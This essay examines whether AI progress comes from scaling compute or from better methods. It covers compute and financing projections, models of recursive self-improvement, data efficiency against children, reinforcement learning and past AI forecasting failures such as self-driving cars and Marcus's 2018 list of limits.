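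The most important threshold for this subject is human performance. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess programs, which may keep improving through many more orders of magnitude of compute. But any cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion. Endlessly rising costs are a problem for anyone who wants endlessly better machines, but matching people takes only a fixed level of ability. If scaling can reach that level at all, the cost is finite and falls as chips and methods improve. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much more scaling human-level AI would take, or whether it would also need significant new algorithms.

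### How long can compute keep growing?

In work commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI projects that the largest models in 2030 will train on 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The computing clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and draw gigawatts of power, but Epoch AI found no compelling reason why this couldn't happen. By the formulas above, a thousandfold increase in compute would remove about two-thirds of the reducible error under the Chinchilla law, or 29% of the total error under Kaplan's.

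Part of the growth in training compute has come from sources that run out. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which supplied around a third of the increase since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months in about 2027, and longer runs stop making economic sense. Companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

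Annual growth in the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, Epoch AI reports. Developers also need chips to serve paying customers, which leaves fewer for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens for users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

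Power and construction take time as well as money. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Larger projects also take longer to go from decision to use, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

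| What a company has to do | Its investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for investors who want to see results before they commit more, which delays a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. By late 2026 the leading companies showed little sign of this slowdown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven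 months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

Money is the harder limit to judge. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that, on those trends, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was already down to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). Companies that spend more than their operations bring in must draw down savings, borrow or sell shares.

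So far lenders have been willing to finance the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By May 2026 that revenue was above $47 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems reasonable for the next year or two. But much of the debt was easy to sell because Google and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover some of the losses if payments stopped. Both companies profit from the same boom, so a downturn that stopped the payments would also make it harder for them to honour their guarantees.

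Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the big companies' forecast spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly flat until 2030. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so with flat spending, the compute that companies buy would grow only about 1.3-fold a year. If training runs grew at the same rate, a 90-fold increase would take seventeen years instead of three, and a million-fold increase would take more than fifty. The spending forecasts may be unreliable, since the Wall Street consensus for 2026 alone rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Still, fourfold annual growth in training compute can't last much longer without an economic transformation. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies had absorbed the rest of the world's AI chips, spending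 would have to more than double every year to sustain that growth. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass a tenth of today's world output by 2031.

Even if spending stopped growing, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly. Flat spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years, and researchers could train new models on a fixed amount of compute. How much they would gain from this depends on whether better methods still help when compute stops growing.

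### Would progress stop when compute does?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include a simple model in which it would. Call a model's capability $C$ (which up to now stood for compute), its training compute $T$ and the efficiency of its methods $A$. Researchers usually equate capability with effective compute, $C = A\times T$. But if the best methods pay off only at large scale, an extreme version would be

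$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

If $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 adds nothing more, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. Capability stays at $T^2$ until somebody buys more chips. If compute also rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold.

Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme case and give another explanation for the evidence behind it. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and wanted such methods. If compute were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. There is some evidence that such improvements exist. The training time needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which Cunningham and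 colleagues credit to better algorithms. Such fast improvement at a scale that is tiny by current standards is hard to reconcile with the model's complete standstill. It doesn't show that progress would be as fast without the boom, since people with much larger budgets may have discovered some of the methods.

A related argument concerns the "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this can happen depends on how much methods improve for a given increase in research effort. The usual estimates of this are too high because they include gains that appear only when training runs use more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixtures of experts save only about 10% of the compute when researchers discover them,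 but give a fourfold gain after training runs have grown a thousandfold.

Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare new methods with ones only months old, and compute doesn't grow a thousandfold in a few months. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the efficiency gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the bias, the company can train a smaller model with the new methods and the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

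These numbers are also invented, so they illustrate how to measure the bias but not how large it is. The same test would also show how accurate the standstill model is. If that model were right and methods were already ahead of compute, the gain on the old budget would be close to 1. Companies could run the test with models they already have, and Davidson wants them to publish the results. Even a small bias would matter more in a long freeze, because methods designed for ever larger runs would become less and less relevant.

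Suppose methods can keep improving on fixed compute. AI would still have to speed up research enough to offset the fact that improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for progress to accelerate without more people or chips as a product of three terms:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times u\times s > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so this term is about 1. The last term, $s$, is how much capability rises with efficiency, which is about 6.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The middle term, $u$, is the extra research effort that one more index point provides, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

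Cunningham and colleagues estimate $u$ at about 9%, using a productivity figure they think is very likely too high. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortfall that large would mean that AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That range overlaps with the 1.4- to 2-fold gain that technical workers reported for themselves in a METR survey from early 2026. So the gap between 9% and Naam's figure may depend mostly on how much faster AI makes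 people work, which nobody has measured well.

Both estimates are averages over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. But when METR paid for agents to speed up the training of a small model, the agents found easy improvements cheaply and then made little progress after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more. On present evidence, the loop is too weak to replace growth in compute, though it is getting stronger. Naam, who expects very rapid progress anyway, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

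### What a slowdown would reveal

Suppose that spending levels off in 2028 and AI's abilities level off with it. Supporters of the brute-force reading would be right that the pace of progress had depended on money, but the slowdown would mostly reflect how much investors were willing to pay and how fast factories could make chips. It would show that to match people, this family of methods needs more compute than had been used by then, but not that anyone had to discover a new principle. If the scaling law still held, the missing abilities would be too expensive for now.

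Researchers need compute to look for better methods. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A company with a fixed budget would therefore find new ideas more slowly, so a slowdown in progress wouldn't show that methods had run out. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the company was short of ideas or had run too few experiments.

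If abilities kept improving at nearly the old rate while compute stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the brute-force reading, because the gains would have to come from better methods. The strongest evidence against the expense reading would be a stall in abilities while compute was still growing fast, since more spending would no longer be improving them. Instead, by November 2026, time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling faster than before, although growth in new computing capacity had slowed since 2023.

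## Did the models copy human intelligence from human text?

Language models learn from text that people spent thousands of years writing, so critics suspect that the models' success may show only that intelligence is easy to copy once people have written enough of it down. Similarly, someone who traces a map in an afternoon reproduces the result of years of surveying without showing that surveying is easy.

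The objection depends on distinguishing two tasks. The first is building a machine that can do what people do, given the text people have already written. The second is building a machine that could have produced that text, or that can extend it as people do. Progress in deep learning is direct evidence about how hard the first task is, but the critics think it reveals little about the second.

Even if the models did copy human intelligence from human text, much of the argument still holds. Most intellectual work, such as drafting a contract or fixing a familiar kind of bug, closely resembles work people have already recorded, so a good enough copy could do it. Research is different because its purpose is to add to that record. People also start by copying. Nobody works out arithmetic alone, and a person who grew up without any culture would prove no theorems. So learning from a record doesn't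 by itself rule out intelligence, and the important question is what the learner can add.

### Two versions of the objection

The best-known version comes from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and three co-authors. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), they argue that a language model gives people access to what others know, as print, libraries and markets do. Just as a market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, a language model condenses a vast body of text into something people can question. It can also rearrange the material, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

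Farrell and colleagues argue that the simple learning algorithms are "not really the key to the models' success". They give more of the credit to the web, libraries and the tens of thousands of people who rate the models' answers. Culture, they add, also needs people who can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals, because "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do these things, but they deny that scaling up language models will produce one that can. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, repeat the view and call it a category error to treat the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

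Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested the difference between imitating and innovating. They asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and GPT-4 about 76%. Older models did much worse, so the gap looks more like one that was closing than a fixed limit.

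Farrell and colleagues are surely right that the models couldn't do without the text, but a method that could learn from it was also necessary. Older methods, such as tables of which words tend to follow which, got much less out of the same text.

The other main version comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it learned as the brain does. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes pretraining as turning observations directly into behaviour. A model that has seen a word follow a passage will write that word after that passage. People don't work this way. A listener who doesn't understand a speaker will usually ask for an explanation, not repeat the speaker's words. The companion essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), argues that imitation produces impressive abilities quickly but is naturally limited to what people already know.

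Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has discovered. He cites the human brain as evidence, because its design fits in a fairly small genome and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes guesses that a machine with this core could train from scratch on roughly one gaming chip, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of work.

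So the copying objection doesn't always imply that intelligence is hard to reproduce. If Byrnes is right, it needs few ideas, little data and very little compute, and nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the central idea. Byrnes compares this to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted everyone even though its proof might turn out to be elegant. (The proof that arrived the following year is enormous in its computer-checked form, although its main idea may still be short.)

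### What a child hears and what a model reads

Critics often point to the amount of training data as a sign that the models learn in an inferior way. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research showing that children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. The larger of the two Chinese models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained on 33 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 25 trillion words, which a child would take 2.5 million years to hear at that rate.

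| Learner | Words | Compared with a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child by the age of five | 50 million | 1 |
| BabyLM contest, smaller limit | 10 million | one-fifth |
| BabyLM contest, larger limit | 100 million | 2 times |
| Model that starts to learn from examples in its prompt | 2–4 billion | 40–75 times |
| DeepSeek's larger model | about 25 trillion | 500,000 times |

The last row exaggerates the gap because the model also learned programming, medicine and several languages, which five-year-olds don't know. It would be fairer to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and test it on something the child can do. Researchers have done this since 2023 in the yearly BabyLM Challenge, which limits training to 10 million or 100 million words. In the contest's first year, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* put the usual gap between models and children at 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

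The main grammar test has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and the model scores a point if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Individual people agree with the official answers nearly 90% of the time, and a group's combined answers agree 96% of the time. Bazin and colleagues report that the best contest model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

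A network with no grammar built in therefore seems able to learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first contest, draw a similar conclusion, though they add that the models' learning mechanisms aren't plausible in people.

To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Someone who moved the first one would say "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children hear few sentences that would rule out moving the first "is", yet they don't adopt that rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky inferred from cases like this that people are born with constraints specific to language. Small language models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and increasing their training text from 10 million words to 50 million didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that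 language models have neither refuted nor confirmed Chomsky's argument.

Progress on the contest's grammar test has been slow. The 2023 winner scored 80% after training on 10 million words, and the best score since is 81%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular idea, putting the text in a helpful order, was again not the most effective, and that new network designs and training objectives did better. It also reports that the models had been trained on too little text to learn a task reliably from examples in the prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round that keeps the same limits and adds Dutch and Chinese.

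A contest among small teams isn't a strong test of what is possible, and no leading company has put comparable money into learning from 100 million words. But the 2025 rules gave the models an advantage over children by letting them train on the same text ten times. The best available evidence is still that machines need considerably more language than children do to learn the same grammar.

### What the gap does and doesn't show

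Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a child doesn't start out like a network with random weights. A full count of the child's data would somehow include evolution's contribution.

There is a limit to how much evolution can have passed on, though. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Children can't inherit anything like a trained model. They can inherit a good way of learning and some useful biases. (They also see, touch and ask questions, which no text-only model does, but blind children learn to talk as well, so pictures can't be the whole explanation.)

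The data gap is therefore good evidence that a much more data-efficient way of learning exists and that current models don't have it. It doesn't show how complicated that method is or how long people would need to find it. Evolution could have needed an enormous search to find even a simple method.

The gap also matters less where the text already exists, because people have done the writing and copying it costs a company very little. A model's need for data becomes a serious obstacle in subjects where people have written little, such as a new science or the unwritten knowledge that keeps a factory running. Developers now supplement human text with text that models write. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models, reports about 10 trillion tokens of it. But the models that write it generally learned from people first, so later models trained on it still depend on human writing.

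### AlphaZero had no human games to copy

In 2017 DeepMind built a program, AlphaZero, that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It works as follows.

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$, together with an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At first the weights are random, so both are useless.
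2. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 800 continuations. Moves that turn out well get more attention, which gives an improved set of probabilities $\pi_a$.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the result $z$.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

The first term trains the network to predict who will win, and the second trains it to suggest the moves that the search rated best. A small extra term keeps the weights from growing too large. The search usually finds better moves than the network would suggest on its own, so learning from those moves improves the network, and the next search starts from that stronger network.

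After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, allowed a more direct comparison between copying human play and discovering how to play. DeepMind trained one network on the games of human experts and another of the same design by self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but it beat the network trained on human games within a day of training.

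These results show that a simple method can produce expertise that people didn't supply. They also show that needing a lot of data isn't a sign of copying. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, about 400 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for thirty years.

But board games are unusually well suited to self-play. The rules are exact, a program can easily play as many games as it needs, and the winner is always clear. The Skeptic in Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* argues against self-play for language models on the grounds that new reasoning has no "concrete win condition". Byrnes still expects AI modelled on the brain to resemble AlphaZero, taking a long time to reach human level and then a short time to surpass it.

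### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Mathematics and programming have something like a win condition, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of step-by-step reasoning, raised a pretrained model's score on a hard school mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%. By 2026 reinforcement learning had become a routine stage of training. For its newer models, for instance, DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, and merges them into one model.

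Unlike AlphaZero, all of these models start from human text. The gains since 2024 still come from copying people if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use methods it picked up from them, but not if it gives the model new methods.

Researchers usually investigate this by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt will solve it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve 92% of the problems on average, and the trained model 50%. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced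 the range of problems it can solve.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models trained further with reinforcement learning beat the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The same year, Shao and colleagues rewarded one model at random, and its score on competition problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach any mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. However, random rewards did little for models from other families.

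Other experiments from 2025 point the other way. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some tasks that it had failed on every attempt before this training. Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve problems that combined more than two. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect.

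Counting successes over many attempts is also flawed. In the American competition that many of these studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes be right by luck. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers with correct working, the trained models kept their lead at every number of attempts allowed.

These studies suggest that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities the model already has, while longer and more varied runs can add new ones, especially by combining existing skills. But the studies used small models and modest budgets, and the leading companies haven't published similar tests of the systems behind the 2026 results.

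Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be already present. Byrnes gives some admittedly invented numbers for a difficult proof. A model with random weights would write the proof with probability $10^{-50}$, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and one that has been through all the later stages with probability 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. (Byrnes puts the share at 99%.)

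This way of counting is misleading, because learning to spell and write sentences accounts for many of those 47 factors. By the same measure, nearly all of a human mathematician's ability would come from learning to write. A better test is whether the original model would have found the answer in a feasible number of attempts. If its chance was one in a hundred per attempt, the model already had the ability and reinforcement learning made it more reliable, but if its chance was one in a trillion trillion, the ability was new for practical purposes.

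### Do new proofs go beyond the record?

The proofs of 2026 went beyond the written record in the sense that nobody had written them before. It is harder to judge whether their ideas were new, because a proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid but not that it is original.

Before the November proofs, some observers saw a clear limit to what AI could do in mathematics. *creative math research by ai as the latest sign of the end*, a LessWrong discussion from around August 2026, includes the claim that mathematicians regarded all of AI's results so far as recombinations of known ideas. One participant said AI typically succeeded by noticing that an object met the conditions of an existing theorem, which settled a conjecture. Another thought finding counterexamples was a separate and useful talent. Several had watched models make no progress, repeatedly restating a problem in new notation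 and reporting that only one lemma was missing.

The same discussion contains a more specific argument for a ceiling. A Go program can discover winning ideas in training because every game has the same rules. By this argument, a model for mathematical research would have to discover in training the ideas that some future problem will need, which amounts to doing the research in advance. This seems too strong, because a model can learn general ways of searching in training and find the particular idea later, as people do, and models now use a lot of compute while answering.

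Originality is also a matter of degree. One participant pointed out that inventing calculus took a great deal of creativity, even though people had long understood slopes and areas. If recombining known ideas is enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, even with a mathematician's guidance, then recombination covers much more of mathematical discovery than one would expect from the word.

A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before 1900, let it check its own work and learn from the results, and see whether it arrives at relativity. Patel's Skeptic argues that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing the theory afterwards didn't make him more intelligent, which is why this would be a better test than an exam. A model that only copies should stall close to where its text ends, so success would be close to decisive evidence that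 the model can create. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900 than current models train on, and the model might fail only because it had too little training data.

Byrnes suggests a harsher version, training a language model on text that contains no grammatical language. The model wouldn't start producing grammar. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no shared language, created a new sign language with its own grammar. But they did so as a community, with younger children building on the signs of older ones, so the fair comparison would be with many models that can learn from one another over several generations.

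Researchers are already running a rough version of the test in mathematics. OpenAI's October results needed little human guidance, but people had posed the questions, and the models had been trained on almost everything that mathematicians have written about such problems. A series of models would give stronger evidence of creating rather than copying if they chose their own problems, invented concepts that mathematicians then adopted, and improved by training on each other's results without new ideas from people.

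## Have the easy parts of intelligence simply come first?

If AI has reproduced the easy parts of intelligence first, as critics suspect, anyone who extrapolates from recent progress will overestimate future progress. This worry is much older than deep learning, so there are decades of evidence about when it was justified.

### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the mistaken assumption that any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a line that ends in general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards a moon landing. The monkey gets closer to the moon with every branch, but its progress stops at the top of the tree. Hubert Dreyfus (2012) was still making this criticism in *A History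 of First Step Fallacies*, more than fifty years after the Dartmouth conference.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives examples of the fallacy of mistaking a narrow advance for a first step toward general intelligence. People welcomed Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, as the first step of a revolution, and later described IBM's Watson and GPT-3 in similar terms. Deep Blue does seem to fit the fallacy, because nobody got a general machine by extending its chess search. GPT-3 doesn't, because companies reached the mathematical results of 2026 by building on the same kind of network and the same pretraining. The fallacy is a real mistake, but recognizing it doesn't tell anyone whether a particular method is near its limit.

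Another fallacy Mitchell describes is the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but had enormous trouble matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People don't notice the work their brains do when they look at a room, so they underrate it.

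If Moravec's paradox is right, we would expect machines to master abstract reasoning early, and to prove theorems before they can clear a table. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore be less impressive than it looks.

But deep learning hasn't followed Moravec's order very closely. Its first big successes, between 2012 and 2016, were in recognising objects and speech, which belong to the old, unconscious part of the mind. Mitchell's list of things people do without much thought, written in mid-2021, includes carrying on a conversation. ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022, when language models were still unreliable at long sums. A better-fitting rule is that deep learning succeeds early where there are plenty of examples or where a computer can mark the answers. There are plenty of examples of pictures, speech and text, and computers can mark answers in mathematics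 and code. Physical skills mostly have neither advantage, which would explain why robots lag even if movement isn't especially hard in itself.

The paradox also matters less if the goal is only to reproduce intellectual work, unless such work depends on having a body. Mitchell calls the belief that intelligence is all in the brain another fallacy. But language models have no bodies and can now do a great deal of intellectual work, so the strong view that such work requires a body looks wrong.

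### The false alarms of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious. Two years later Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. A few years after that, Marvin Minsky thought most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

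All of them were wrong by decades. Mitchell describes what followed as a cycle of springs and winters. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing how little perceptrons could do. Two government reports in 1973 were scathing about the field's prospects, and funding collapsed. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, but these broke down in unfamiliar situations because the human experts they imitated relied on common sense that nobody had written into the rules. When Mitchell finished a PhD in 1990, Mitchell was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

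Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argues in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later retellings exaggerate even that peak. After 1973 few experts saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about selling narrow expert systems. Holden Karnofsky took a similar view in 2016, which is partly why he put the chance of disruptive AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

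If they are right, there has been roughly one false alarm about human-level AI, raised by a small group of colleagues, rather than one every decade. That is weak grounds for dismissing later forecasts. Opinion varied even within that group. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) recalled that his 1958 plan for programs with common sense had seemed difficult when he proposed it, so he had always thought AI would probably be a hard scientific problem.

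The early forecasters also had very little evidence. They had seen programs prove textbook theorems in logic and play decent checkers, and they extrapolated from that to everything else. Mitchell's list of optimistic forecasts also includes one from 2008, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. In late 2026 that looks somewhat early, but the error is much smaller than Simon's.

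### Self-driving cars and the long tail

The self-driving car is the best modern example of a false alarm. In 2015 The Guardian predicted that its readers would become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million within a year. None of these predictions came true. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) had warned that the whole field could face a sharp downturn if driverless cars disappointed.

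Ordinary driving is mostly repetitive, and self-driving cars learned to handle it fairly quickly. The hard part is the long tail, a very large number of situations that are each very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It will then meet something odd about every 10,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, it will have met only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. If engineers fix all of those, the car will still meet an unfamiliar kind about every 11,000 miles, so the testing will hardly have helped. After 10 million miles of testing, with every kind it met fixed, it will still meet an unfamiliar one about every 27,000 miles.

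Checking that the problem is solved also takes a long time. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe, its makers need it to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, the distance at which $e^{-rm}=0.05$.

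A person who has never seen a mattress in the road will still steer round it, because people know roughly how mattresses behave. Mitchell thinks deep networks lack this understanding and instead learn shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answer in training for the wrong reasons. The long tail of rare situations tends to expose these shortcuts.

Rare situations delayed self-driving cars but didn't stop them. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and by spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a few American cities. It got there partly by limiting its cars to areas it has mapped and letting them get advice from remote staff. People who said in 2015 that the last few per cent would take longer than everything before were right, but there is less support for the conclusion that it needed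 a different kind of AI.

How much a long tail matters depends on how serious a failure is. If a model finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts, a proof checker can reject the other ninety-nine. But a self-driving car that crashed on one trip in a hundred would be too dangerous to use. Success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence about any job in which mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can check the work beforehand.

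### What became of Marcus's ten limits

In 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised deep learning since its revival in 2012, listed ten problems with it. The list is useful because it is specific and came out before the language models. The verdicts in the right-hand column are judgements, and Marcus would probably dispute some of them.

| Limit in 2018 | Marcus's example | Late 2026 |
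|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People learn an invented word from one definition | Partly overcome: models can do this too, but only after training on trillions of words |
| Transfers badly to new situations | An Atari program failed when the paddle moved slightly | Mostly overcome in games: the best models solve ones they have never seen |
| Can't handle nested structure | Clauses inside clauses | Overcome: models write very long proofs and programs |
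| Can't draw open-ended inferences | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Overcome for short texts like these |
| Opaque | Millions of weights with no labels | Still standing |
| Ignores prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Overcome for questions in words |
| Confuses cause with correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Partly overcome: models can find out by experiment how a simple game works |
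| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of 2013 | Partly overcome: models can read the news, but their weights stay fixed |
| Easy to fool | A network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Partly overcome: 67% on doctored pictures in 2022 |
| Hard to engineer with | Works in one setting, with no guarantee for the next | Still standing |

The limits that deep learning has overcome mostly concern what the systems can do, while the two still fully in place concern whether engineers can understand the systems and rely on them. Opacity is a serious safety problem and makes intelligence hard to explain, but it doesn't make it hard to reproduce.

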